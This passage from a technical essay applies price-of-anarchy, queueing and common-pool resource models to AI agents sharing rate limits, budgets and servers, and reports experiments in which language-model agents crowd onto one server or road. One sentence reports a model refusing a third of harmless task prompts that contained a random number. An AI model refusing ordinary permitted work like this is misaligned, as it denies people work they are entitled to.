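The two bounds depend on b in opposite directions, because busy servers reduce the total backlog while idle servers give the agent with the longest backlog a chance to be served. These effects cancel exactly in the sum N + K·L, so the sum's change is at most (D − (1 − λₘₐₓ)K)·W. This is negative under the condition above, so large backlogs tend to shrink.

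Two cases with a total demand of 1 show how much the size of the agents matters:

| Agents | λₘₐₓ | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two with arrival rates of 0.5 | 0.5 | above 2 |
| Twenty with arrival rates of 0.05 | 0.05 | above about 1.05 |

A short calculation explains these numbers. Suppose n agents, all with backlogs, choose at random among a very large number of slow, identical servers with a total capacity of K requests per step. If a fraction f of the servers is free, the agents get about n·f requests accepted per step, while the busy servers complete K(1 − f). These rates must balance, so f = K/(K + n), which is also the number of requests each agent gets accepted per step. With two agents and a capacity of 1.8, each agent gets 0.47 requests accepted per step, but 0.5 arrive, so both backlogs grow. With twenty agents and a capacity of 1.1, each gets 0.052 accepted, which is just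 enough to keep up with arrivals.

In the worst case, the two agents leave half of the capacity idle because they often try a busy server while others are free. Servers reject a much larger share of the twenty agents' attempts, but these agents make ten times as many attempts in total, so a free server rarely stays free for long.

### Resources that recharge after use

For a single agent that always has something to send, the buffered servers are an example of recharging bandits, a learning problem that Kleinberg and Immorlica introduced in 2018, in which an option becomes more rewarding the longer the agent goes without choosing it. Here, a server that the agent last tried d steps ago is free with probability 1 − (1 − μ)^d.

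As in the endpoint example, the regret calculation ignores recharging, but here the error helps. A server that the agent neglects stays free, so always using that server looks better in hindsight with each step. To avoid regret, the agent has to spread its requests across servers.

Palma Foster and Tardos turn this into a precise guarantee. Define a server's odds as ρⱼ = μⱼ/(1 − μⱼ), and let ρ be the sum over all servers. After accepting a request, server j stays busy for 1/ρⱼ further steps on average. If it accepts Rⱼ requests in T steps, it was therefore available in about T − Rⱼ/ρⱼ of them. An agent without regret must have had at least this many requests accepted in total. Calling the total R, this gives Rⱼ ≥ ρⱼ(T − R), and adding up over the servers gives

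R/T ≥ ρ/(1 + ρ)

If the servers have rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent is guaranteed to get at least 0.606 requests accepted per step. Its backlog stays bounded if fewer than 0.606 requests arrive per step, even though no single server could handle more than 0.5.

In this example, an optimal policy that knows the service rates gets at most 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.685. In general, a lone agent that learns without regret achieves at least 77% of the optimum, so the optimum is at most 1.29 times what the agent gets. The agent's share approaches 77% when there are many slow, identical servers with total odds of about 1.79. An agent that picks among these servers at random has no regret and gets 0.64 requests accepted per step, while one that uses them in rotation gets 0.83 because each server has as long as possible to recharge.

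Ordinary learning rules may well end up near the lower figure. Palma Foster and Tardos simulated EXP3, a standard rule for agents that see only the result of their own choice, on the three servers above. Over 100 million steps it averaged 0.6062, almost exactly the guaranteed minimum.

They also ran it with arrival rates slightly below that minimum. The average backlog rose sharply at first, then fell and leveled off. Both the peak and the final level were higher when arrival rates were closer to the minimum. A stable system can therefore still have long waits, especially while its agents are learning.

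### When a refusal uses up the limit

All of these results assume that a rejected request has no effect except that the agent loses its turn. The small factor for many light agents depends heavily on this assumption. When all twenty agents have backlogs and capacity is just above 1.05, they make 20 attempts per step and the servers reject about 19 of them.

The model even requires a smaller factor when agents try more often, because it measures arrival rates per step, and a step is the time between an agent's attempts. Two agents that each receive a request every two seconds and try once a second have arrival rates of 0.5 and need a factor of 2. If they try ten times a second, their arrival rates fall to 0.05 and the factor falls to 1.05, although the work and the servers are the same.

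This advice can be disastrous on an API that counts unsuccessful requests toward the limit, as OpenAI's does. The extent of the damage depends on the limiter's exact algorithm, which providers do not publish. Anthropic names only a general method, the token bucket, and OpenAI names none, so outsiders can't calculate throughput when many agents retry.

One can calculate it for an assumed limiter that records the time of every attempt, including the ones it refuses, and accepts a new one only if it has recorded fewer than 60 in the past minute. Programmers do build limiters like this. The recipe in antirez's *Rate Limiting Patterns* deletes the entries older than the window, counts the rest and records the new attempt, all before the program decides whether to accept it.

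If agents make 120 evenly spaced attempts per minute, this limiter accepts the first 60, which takes half a minute. After that, the past minute always contains at least 60 attempts, so the limiter accepts nothing while they continue at that rate. If they stop completely, it would accept a new attempt after about 30 seconds. If they slow to 30 attempts per minute, it starts accepting some again after about 40 seconds.

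The collapse is less abrupt when attempts come at random times, because quiet minutes occur by chance:

| Attempts per minute | Accepted if evenly spaced | Accepted if random |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 45 |
| 60 | 60 | 29 |
| 70 | 0 | 7 |
| 80 | 0 | less than 1 |

A limiter that counted only accepted requests would still accept nearly 60 per minute at the higher rates. The previous section gave a bound of 1 + 1/(1 − ρ) for queues in which failed attempts use up a share ρ of the supply. Here ρ approaches 1, so that bound grows without limit.

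Agents can get stuck in this state even when the limit is far above what they need. Suppose 20 agents normally send one request a minute each, a third of the limit, and resend a refused request every ten seconds. If rejections used no capacity, as in the queueing model, each agent would have an arrival rate of 1/6 per ten-second step, and capacity of 1.2 times demand would be enough. Here the agents have three times demand, but they can still get stuck if they all start at once with four requests each. The limiter accepts 60 requests and refuses 20, say one from each agent. The agents then make 120 attempts per minute together, and none ever succeeds. To prevent this with capacity alone, the operator would need a limit of about 120 per minute, six times demand. The required capacity now depends on how fast agents retry, whereas in the queueing theorem it depends on how much work they have.

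*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) reports a real collapse of this kind, in a test of a proxy that moves conversations to a second model provider when the first fails. The second provider, Google's Gemini, allowed 15 requests per minute on its free tier. When 100 conversations moved at once and each resent its request every two seconds, they made about 3,000 attempts per minute. Gemini kept refusing requests, and the proxy eventually ran out of network connections and crashed. We would expect the continued refusals if refused requests counted toward the limit, but the crash makes it hard to separate the causes.

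Their remedy was exponential backoff with jitter, in which a client waits longer after each failure and adds a small random delay so that clients don't all return together. Pandey and Singh call this necessary and sufficient to resolve the problem, and they then completed 750 transfers without a dropped connection. However, those transfers used Anthropic's Claude because Gemini's limit was still too low for the test. Their formula also caps the wait at 30 seconds. A hundred clients waiting 30 seconds each still make 200 attempts per minute, which would keep the assumed limiter closed at a limit of 15 per minute. To stay below that limit, they would have to wait more than six minutes and 40 seconds on average, and a client can't calculate this without knowing how many others there are.

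The shortage would eventually end if backoff had no low cap, or if clients gave up. OpenAI advises customers to limit the number of attempts and the total time spent retrying, and to treat any waiting time in the response as a minimum. It also warns about nested retries. If an agent makes up to six attempts, and its client library makes up to three tries for each, a single request can turn into 18.

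Some retrying is still useful. Agyemang and colleagues switched off parts of their proxy in a simulation of 11 agents that gave up at the first unrecoverable error. Nine of the 11 failed when the proxy only limited how many requests were in progress at once. Retrying refused requests mattered more than any of the proxy's other functions. The proxy also holds requests back, so the agents' early attempts use up none of the provider's limit. This restores the condition that the queueing guarantees depend on.

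## Budgets that do not refill and stocks that shrink

The queueing guarantees assume that servers keep working at a steady rate, so an agent that falls behind can catch up. An agent that has spent a fixed budget can't catch up by waiting, and the result depends entirely on what it spent the budget on.

### Rationing a fixed budget

Suppose several agents share a budget of 100 units. One agent has tasks worth 10 per unit, and every other agent has tasks worth 1 per unit. Each has enough work to use the whole budget, and all draw at the same speed until nothing is left. No agent gains by holding back, because the others would take whatever it left. A planner would give all 100 units to the first agent, for a total value of 1,000.

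| Low-value agents | Units per agent | Total value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 550 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 190 | 5.3 |
| 99 | 1 | 109 | 9.2 |

With n agents, one of which has tasks worth v times as much as everyone else's, the price of anarchy is

nv / (n − 1 + v)

This never exceeds n or v, and it approaches v as more low-value agents join. How fast agents draw matters as much as how many there are. A single low-value agent that draws nine times as fast as the high-value agent also leaves the high-value agent only 10 units.

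The urgent and routine agents that shared a queue lost value in the same way, but the routine agents eventually switched to a fallback because the waits grew long. A shrinking budget doesn't prompt them to switch, because the last unit is as easy to get as the first.

If all tasks are worth the same and agents use every unit, the total is 100 however they divide the budget, and the price of anarchy is 1. All the loss in the table comes from low-value tasks displacing higher-value ones.

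### Why Vetta's bound does not help

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved a bound of 2 for a broad class of games in which agents produce value instead of incurring costs. It seems a natural candidate for shared budgets. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, restate its conditions:

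1. An agent's payoff is at least as large as the fall in total value if that agent dropped out.
2. The agents' payoffs add up to no more than the total value.
3. An agent adds no more to a larger group than it would to a smaller one. Mathematicians call this property submodularity.
4. An extra agent never lowers the total.

A game that meets the first two conditions is a valid utility game. If it meets all four, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + c, where c, between 0 and 1, measures how much an agent's contribution shrinks when others are present.

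The budget game meets the first two conditions. When there is one low-value agent, it receives a payoff of 50, while the total would be 450 higher without it. The payoffs also add up to the total. But the fourth condition fails because adding the low-value agent cuts the total from 1,000 to 550.

Vetta also proved a weaker guarantee that needs only the first three conditions. The total is at least half of the optimum minus the harm that the agents' equilibrium choices would do if added to it. Here the guarantee is (1,000 − 450)/2 = 275, and the actual total of 550 is well above it. With a second low-value agent, even this guarantee no longer applies. Adding the first low-value agent changes the total by −450, and adding the second changes it by −150. The second agent therefore does less harm in the larger group than it would have done in the smaller one, which violates submodularity.

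The bound of 2 does apply when agents have tasks of equal value and an alternative to drawing on the budget. Suppose ten agents can each either draw on a budget worth 100 in total or do a side job worth 9.9. If all ten draw on the budget, each gets 10, so none switches, and the total is 100. A planner would leave the budget to one agent and assign the side job to the other nine, for a total of 189.1. The ratio is 1.89, and it approaches 2 with more agents if the side job is always worth slightly less than an equal share of the budget.

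Liu and colleagues show that the guarantee improves when agents form groups that maximize their joint payoff, but their proof requires the same four conditions. Grouping can still help in the budget game. If the high-value agent and four of the nine low-value agents form a team, the team does best when those four stop drawing on the budget. That raises the total from 190 to 250, which is a quarter of the optimum.

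### Spending a budget too early

Agents with identical tasks can also waste a budget if the value of a unit depends on when they use it. *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players* (Mitra and Sorger, 2014) studies agents that share a supply that never grows back, much like prepaid API credit. Each additional unit an agent uses within a period is worth less to it, so it is better to spread the supply over time. The paper proves that the agents together use up the supply faster when there are more of them and more slowly when they are more patient.

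For example, suppose the value of an agent's daily use is the square root of the amount, and value that arrives a day later counts for 90% as much. In their equilibrium, agents use a fixed share of what is left each day:

| Agents | Share used per day | Ratio of best to actual total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, or a planner | 19% | 1 |
| 2 | 61% | 1.28 |
| 10 | 99% | 2.10 |

An agent has little reason to save a unit for tomorrow, because it would have to share that unit with everyone else. The ratio never exceeds about 2.29 in this example, because even a budget used up on the first day produces some value.

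More patient agents spend more slowly, but the loss is larger. If value received a day later counts for 99% as much, two agents together use 25% of what remains each day instead of 61%. But the planner now uses only 2%, so the ratio for two agents rises to 2.01.

### A fishery with many agents

With a stock, early use also reduces what grows back. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) gives the standard model, in which two countries fish the same waters. The stock is scaled so that it equals 1 when nobody fishes. If the countries leave y after the harvest, the next season starts with y^α, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, leaving 0.25 gives 0.5 next season. Each country's benefit in a season is the logarithm of its catch, and a benefit one season later counts β times as much.

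*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) gives the equilibrium for any number of agents, n. One can derive it by asking what 1% more fish is worth to an agent. If it takes a fixed fraction of the stock, its catch is 1% larger now. The next season's stock is α% larger, the one after that α²%, and so on. When it discounts these gains by β and adds them up, the agent values leaving 1% more in the lake at αβ/(1 − αβ) times the value of catching 1% more today. It therefore maximizes

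log(own catch) + [αβ/(1 − αβ)] · log(amount left)

and the best division is

amount left = [αβ/(1 − αβ)] · own catch

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the agents leave 0.82 times what any one of them catches. A joint manager would leave 0.82 times the total catch. If s is the share of the stock left after the harvest, each agent's catch is a share (1 − s)/n, and solving for s gives

s = αβ / (n − (n − 1)αβ)

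The stock is steady when it regrows to the same size each season. For α = 0.5, that size is s, so the total harvest per season is s(1 − s).

| Agents | Share left | Total harvest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or joint management | 0.450 | 0.248 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.206 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.070 | 3.54 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 30.7 |

The ratio grows as about 0.3 times the number of agents, so no constant bound like 5/2 can hold for stocks in general, even when the agents are identical.

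The ratio depends on how fast the lake regrows. With ten agents and the same β, it is 1.4 if α is 0.2 and 54 if α is 0.8. When α is close to zero, the lake recovers almost completely however little the agents leave, so each season nearly starts afresh, as in a congestion game.

Patience reduces overuse but doesn't eliminate it. Nowak (2006), in *A note on an equilibrium in the great fish war game*, found that agents who care only about their long-run average benefit sustain a larger stock and harvest than agents who discount the future. But even without discounting (β = 1 in the formula above), ten agents together harvest only 0.083 per season, compared with 0.25 under joint management.

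*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* also shows that this fishery has a potential function. Rosenthal's method for finding an equilibrium therefore still works here when the stock carries over from one period to the next, even though the loss no longer has a fixed limit.

### Why the ratio uses the harvest

The agents in this model maximize logarithms of their catch, but a ratio of logarithms would be meaningless because it depends on the unit in which fish are counted. With two agents, each catches 0.103 per season at equilibrium and would catch 0.124 under joint management. The logarithms of these catches are −2.27 and −2.09, but in units a thousand times smaller they are 4.63 and 4.82, which have a different ratio. If the unit makes the equilibrium catch equal to 1, its logarithm is zero and the ratio is infinite. The ratio of the catches themselves is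 1.20 in any unit. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) likewise applies the price of anarchy to total fishing output.

The steady harvest leaves out the early seasons, when agents catch more than a joint manager would because they are running down the stock. To include those seasons, we can calculate the factor by which all of an agent's catches, present and future, would have to be multiplied to make the agent as well off as under joint management. Whatever the initial stock, this factor is 1.11 for two agents and 2.56 for ten, so the long-run ratios of 1.20 and 3.54 overstate the loss somewhat. The factor also grows without limit as agents join.

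Teams reduce the loss considerably. *Fish Wars* extends the model to coalitions of countries. A team that maximizes the sum of its members' benefits fishes like a single agent, so ten agents in two teams of five would harvest 0.206 in total instead of 0.070. Agents that work for the same owner could also act as a team if their instructions gave them a common objective.

### When someone else maintains the resource

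A resource can survive a growing number of users. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models one responsible population, whose members cut back when the resource runs low, and any number of greedy populations, whose members never do. Each greedy population has a decision-maker who sets its extraction rate and whose payoff is that rate multiplied by the level at which the resource eventually settles.

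The model has exactly one equilibrium in which all greedy populations choose the same rate and the resource survives. As more greedy populations join, the resource settles at a positive level if members of the responsible population are better off conserving when the others conserve and the resource is nearly gone. Otherwise, it dwindles toward zero.

Each greedy population's payoff falls to zero in both cases, but this isn't always a sign of inefficiency. If the incentive to conserve is strong enough, the greedy populations' total payoff is the same whether there is one of them or a hundred, and they merely divide it into smaller parts. Their price of anarchy in this equilibrium is then 1. When the resource dwindles, the total shrinks too. In the simplest version, in which the resource level falls in a straight line as extraction rises, the ratio for M greedy populations is

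(M + 1)² / (4M)

The ratio is 1.125 for two populations and about 3.0 for ten. The fishery has the same ratios when α is 0.5 and agents don't discount the future.

These figures leave out the worst equilibria. Suppose each of two greedy populations alone extracts the resource faster than the responsible population can restore it. The resource is then lost even if one of them changes its rate, so neither can gain by doing so. Vahmian and Paarporn note that infinitely many such equilibria exist and restrict the game to exclude them. Including them makes the price of anarchy infinite.

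### Pools that may collapse

Some resources work normally until they fail all at once. Hota, Garg and Sundaram (2016), in *Fragility of the commons under prospect-theoretic risk attitudes*, model this as a "fragile" common pool. Each agent divides one unit of wealth between a safe option and a shared pool, which is more likely to fail as total use rises. If the pool fails, agents lose everything they put into it. Hota and colleagues prove that failure at equilibrium becomes more likely as the number of agents grows.

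Hota and Sundaram (2018) show in *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes* that use at equilibrium is never below the level that maximizes the agents' total payoff. They also note that, without the risk of failure, the game is a type of congestion game in which agents can split their load between two parallel links.

In one of their examples, the pool fails with probability 0.2 + 0.8x⁴ at total use x. If it survives, each unit in it earns 3x + 1 more than in the safe option. For agents that simply maximize their expected gain, the results are:

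| Agents | Total use | Chance of failure | Ratio of best to actual expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.683 | 37% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.738 | 44% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.856 | 63% | 1.77 |

As more agents join, total use approaches 0.927, where the chance of failure is 79% and the expected gain over the safe option is zero. The ratio therefore also grows without limit, although the loss is very small with two agents.

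People may do worse than these agents. The review *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) describes research in which people see any cut from their usual consumption as a loss and take risks to avoid it, which makes exhaustion significantly more likely. The analysis is harder when there are several pools that can each fail, but Pelekis, Promponas and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Fragile multi-CPR Game* that an equilibrium still exists under mild assumptions.

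### Which AI resources behave like a stock

In most of the pools that AI agents share, such as token buckets, monthly caps and ramp limits, agents can waste what the limit allows them but, unlike in the lake, can't reduce future supply by leaving too little behind. An operator therefore shouldn't expect the loss from an ordinary rate limit to grow in proportion to the number of agents just because it does in a fishery.

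Money that agents invest is a closer match. If several trading agents share an account and reinvest the profits, a large withdrawal leaves less money to grow. The same would be true of a group of agents that pay for computing out of what they earn.

Human goodwill may also behave like a stock. Website operators tolerate some automated visitors, and volunteers who maintain free software answer some automated bug reports. Both can recover from a busy week, but after months of heavy traffic the operators may block all agents and the volunteers may stop answering. Nobody knows the equivalent of α for goodwill, so we can infer the likely direction of the effect from the fishery model, but not its size.

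The fragile model fits systems that fail for everyone at once. A server that runs out of memory can stop every job on it, and a provider that suspends an account cuts off every agent using it. The proxy that crashed under thousands of retries in Pandey and Singh's test is a real example.

### Restraint through repeated play

Economists' well-known reply to these pessimistic results is that agents can punish overfishing if they remember what others did. Levhari and Mirman rule this out by assuming that each agent responds only to the current stock. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) studies the same fishery with agents that remember. They can agree to fish less, and if one breaks the agreement, all return to the Levhari-Mirman equilibrium.

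With α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, this threat is enough to sustain joint management among two, ten or a hundred agents. If there are ten, an agent that cheats can catch about five times its agreed share in the first season, but afterwards it faces a depleted lake and nine others that no longer hold back. It gains overall only if β is below about 0.62. Joosten (2011) similarly finds that overfishing is not inevitable for two agents that maximize their average catch over an infinite future.

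Other assumptions give much less encouraging results. In Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, agents maximize profit, and a cheat can fish the stock down until further fishing no longer pays before the others react. Cooperation lasts only if the number of agents is below

[δ/(1 − δ)] · (π⁰ − π*) / πᵈ

where δ is the discount factor, π⁰ and π* are the total profits per period with and without cooperation, and πᵈ is the cheat's one-time extra profit. When fishing is cheap and the stock grows by at most 20% per period, the largest group that can cooperate has 2 agents if δ is 0.9, 3 if it is 0.95 and 15 if it is 0.99. Raising maximum growth to 50% roughly doubles these numbers. But if one agent has moderately lower costs than the rest, the limit falls to little more than two.

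The two models differ partly because Cave's uses logarithmic utility, which falls without limit as the catch approaches zero, so punishment is severe. An agent that gets half as many tokens usually completes perhaps half as many tasks, which is closer to the loss of profit in Hannesson's model. Hannesson's small groups are therefore probably the better guide for AI agents.

Software agents may also have little stake in future rounds. If an agent has a 10% chance of finishing its work in any round and places no value on what happens afterwards, its discount factor is at most 0.9, however patient it is otherwise. Hannesson also assumes that the others discover cheating after one period, but agents that share an API key may see how much of an allowance is left without seeing who used the rest. One of them can also use up the allowance within seconds.

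Even when restraint is possible, it is only one of several equilibria. Fishing without memory is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the price of anarchy, which depends on the worst equilibrium, does not improve. Restraint is also hard to restore once it breaks down. Cave considers agents that may renegotiate an agreement when all of them would benefit, and finds that repeated or severe cheating limits how much cooperation is possible.

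Resetting the 100-unit budget every month does not improve the outcome, even if the agents are perfectly patient. The low-value agent can always secure 50 units a month by drawing at full speed, so no threat can make it accept fewer on average. That leaves the high-value agent with at most 50 units a month on average, which limits the average total value to 550 a month. To exceed that limit, the high-value agent would have to pay the other to hold back, or the operator would have to rank their tasks.

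## Whether AI agents behave as the bounds assume

Price-of-anarchy bounds apply to agents that are at equilibrium or have no regret, at least approximately. Generating an answer from a prompt, as a language-model agent does, doesn't guarantee either property. Researchers can test for both by recording every agent's choices and calculating what any one agent would have gained by switching alone.

### Nine jobs and two servers

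In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and four rounds to finish it. Each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. B could complete two jobs per round. A was down for the first two rounds and could then complete six per round. When a server received more jobs than it could complete, a lottery decided which ones it completed, and the other agents could try again in the next round. A status report reached the agents two rounds late, so it still showed A as down after A had recovered. Each agent's goal was to finish its own job.

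An agent could discover the recovery only by trying a server that the report listed as down. In one test, the agents had used only B so far. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions when they had only the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules. A 69-word note explaining that A could recover changed this only when the status report was also more detailed. With both, Haiku tried A 99% of the time and Luna 58%.

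The next test examined what agents do once they have evidence that A works. A program fixed the first three rounds so that nine jobs remained for the last round, in which A could complete six and B two. All nine agents saw a record of a job that A had completed in the previous round.

This last decision is a congestion game in which an agent's cost is its chance of rejection:

| Requests to A | Requests to B | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | Jobs completed |
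|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 100% | 67% | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 86% | 100% | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 75% | 100% | 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 67% | – | 6 |

The only split that is a pure equilibrium has seven agents on A and two on B. Moving from A to B would cut an agent's chance of success from 86% to 67%, and moving from B to A would cut it from 100% to 75%. If eight or nine agents use A, any one of them could guarantee its success by moving to B. If six or fewer use A, an agent on B gains by moving to A. Different agents can take the two places on B, but every pure equilibrium completes eight jobs, which is the maximum, so the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 1.

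Claude Haiku 5.5 did not reach this equilibrium. In all 24 groups that had the note about recovery and the success record, all nine agents chose A. They completed six jobs, and three missed the deadline instead of one. Any one agent could have raised its chance of success from 67% to 100% by choosing B, so the outcome was not an equilibrium and no bound on equilibria applies to it.

The agents did not know that nine jobs remained, but this does not seem to explain why the Haiku agents crowded onto A. They still chose A every time when Ezaki and colleagues gave them that number. Giving Luna agents the number raised the share choosing A from 71% to 92% with one version of the status report and lowered it from 100% to 80% with the other.

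In a comparison of five models, Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each sent at least 98% of their requests to A and completed about six jobs. Sol and Opus used a medium level of reasoning, so reasoning alone did not prevent the crowding. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead overused B, the smaller server, sending it 147 of 216 requests, and completed only 4.9 jobs on average.

Crowding is harmless if the chosen server has enough time or capacity. Haiku and Luna agents still crowded onto server A when only six jobs remained or when they could retry in a second round, but they completed every job.

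### Why identical prompts lead to identical choices

The nine agents had identical prompts, and a language model uses its prompt to assign a probability to each possible answer. Each agent therefore had the same probability of choosing A. If that probability was close to 1, they would probably all choose A, even though they could not see and copy one another's choices.

Agents running the same model act most alike when they always give the model's most likely answer. In a pricing experiment, *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) found that four copies of one small model played identically under this setting, so it sampled their answers at random instead.

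Ezaki and colleagues tested whether shared probabilities alone could explain the lost jobs. They estimated the probabilities from 11 groups and used them to predict how many jobs a twelfth group would complete if its agents chose independently. Where choices varied, the predicted averages were off by only 0.06 jobs.

Copies that choose independently can't reliably do as well as a pure equilibrium, even with ideal probabilities. In the nine-job game, they do best when each chooses A with probability 0.74, which completes 7.40 jobs on average. In the equilibrium where all nine use the same probability, each chooses A with probability 0.81, and they complete 7.29 jobs on average. The optimum of eight jobs is 1.10 times that equilibrium average.

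With more resources, crowding can be much worse than the usual bound allows. Suppose ten agents choose among ten identical endpoints, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its endpoint.

| Behaviour | Expected total cost | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on each endpoint | 10 | 1 |
| Each agent picks at random | 19 | 1.9 |
| All agents pick the same endpoint | 100 | 10 |

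A ratio of 10 is four times the 5/2 bound, even though costs are linear. The theorem still holds because it covers only equilibria, and here any agent could cut its cost from 10 to 1 by moving. Identical agents can therefore reach an outcome much worse than the worst equilibrium.

The bound can hold even when agents' choices are correlated. A traffic light correlates drivers' choices, but no driver gains by ignoring it. Roughgarden's result for no-regret agents likewise holds under any correlation between their choices. The bound no longer applies when agents with the same prompt all make the same mistake and each could have gained by acting differently.

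### Giving agents different numbers

If identical prompts cause crowding, different prompts might reduce it. Ezaki and colleagues tested this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the prompt without saying what it was for. The nine agents in a group all received the same number in one version and different numbers in another. Both versions used the same set of prompts overall and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

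| Model | Jobs completed with no number | With the same number | With different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Different numbers helped Sol and Gemini even though the total split of requests between servers hardly changed. Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when the agents in a group shared a number and 158 when their numbers differed. With a shared number, however, agents in the same group mostly chose the same server. In 17 of the 24 groups, every Sol agent chose A. In the other seven, most chose B, and the group completed only two to four jobs.

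Sol seems to have treated high numbers as a reason to choose B. In a related test, it never chose B when the number was below 0.7, but chose it in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. Luna's small improvement was not statistically significant, and Haiku ignored the numbers. Opus was not part of this comparison. In an earlier test, it refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

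Haiku did spread out when it had an explicit rule that agents with numbers below 0.22 must use B and all others must use A. Haiku and Sol followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A partial rule, which assigned some agents to B and let the others choose, was less reliable. It raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the agents that could choose also went to B.

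Random numbers can't guarantee eight completed jobs, because the number of agents that draw less than 0.22 varies from group to group. Ranking the agents from 1 to 9 would remove this variation, since agents 1 to 7 could use A and agents 8 and 9 could use B. But whoever writes such a rule has to know both capacities and the number of jobs. The cooperative queueing algorithm ADEQUA also relies on ranks.

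### When experience does not correct the mistake

The nine agents had only one decision left, so they couldn't learn from the crowding. Feedback doesn't always help, though. In another test, the same two servers both worked from the start, and Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 agents chose A first. The ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight that B rejected all moved back to A. Without these counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished its jobs sooner.

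Agents had much longer to learn in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). In each of 60 rounds, 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads. A trip on a road used by n agents took 20 + 80n/50 minutes. An even split, which gives everyone a 60-minute trip, is both the optimum and the only pure equilibrium. The agents could see their own recent travel times, and in three of the four versions of the experiment they also received a daily message.

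| Daily message | Average travel time | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all agents switch roads every round |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes | Many switch, with uneven splits |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
| The same, plus a warning that others may go there | 95 minutes | About 96% use one road and stay there |

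With the warning, most agents avoided the emptier road because they expected it to fill up. When 47 agents used one road and three used the other, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes, but would have needed only 26 if it had switched while the others stayed. Agents rarely switched, even when the runs continued to round 100.

The agents that received no message also had large regrets. An agent that always used the same road would have found it crowded about every other day and averaged about 60 minutes instead of 96. With no-regret learning, that gap would not persist.

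In both cases, average travel time was about 1.6 times the optimum. This is above the bound of 4/3 for pure equilibria in which each agent picks one resource from a common list. It is below the bound of 5/2, but that is weak evidence that the 5/2 bound holds for AI agents, because in this game average travel time would be only 1.67 times the optimum even if everyone took the same road.

The smoothness proof still gives a bound if we account for the gains that agents fail to take. Hill and colleagues' stability margin, S, is negative if agents would gain by switching alone to their parts of the optimum, and a negative S raises the bound, 5/(2 + 3S). With a split of 47 to 3, 22 agents would have to change roads to reach the optimum, and each could save 69 minutes by being the only one to change. Together these savings are a third of the total travel time, so S is −0.33 and the bound is about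 5. At S = −2/3, the formula's constants no longer give a bound. An operator could use this formula to judge how far a fleet's mistakes weaken the guarantee, but would need to know how agents would have fared with the options they didn't use.

Not all models locked onto one road. The warning made two other model families follow the tip less often, but they still used both roads to some extent, as did GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched on. Giving agents different information also helped. In groups of 20, warning five agents while the rest saw yesterday's times lowered the average time from 71 minutes to 65, but warning all 20 raised it to 95.

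People did better in the same game. Twelve groups of 20 stayed close to an even split, even with the warning. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, less than anyone would need at equilibrium.

### Experiments in which agents approach equilibrium

Language-model agents can also settle at the equilibrium the theory predicts. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, Liu, Yang and Yin (2025) had 40 agents choose daily between two routes. The first took 20 minutes plus three for every agent on it, and the second took 40 minutes plus one for every agent on it. On the first day, all 40 agents chose the first route, and each took 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 used the first route and 25 the second, and both routes took 65 minutes. This split is the game's only pure equilibrium,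 and its total travel time is within 1% of the optimum.

The prompts helped these agents by making them reluctant to change their habits. Some agents therefore moved while others in the same situation stayed, which is similar to the effect of different numbers. In a companion experiment on departure times, agents without this instruction converged more slowly or not at all. The prompts also reminded agents that others were adjusting. Without this reminder, agents in the departure-time experiment left earlier and earlier to avoid traffic. Thinking about others therefore helped in that experiment, although it caused the crowding in the road experiment with warnings.

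How an agent's history is presented also affects its behavior. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) reports on 18 GPT-4o agents that played two routing games for 40 rounds each. In the first, agents chose between two identical routes. The second added a free bridge that let them combine the load-dependent parts of both routes. At equilibrium, every agent uses the bridge and incurs a cost of 360, about 1.21 times the cost of about 298 in the best outcome.

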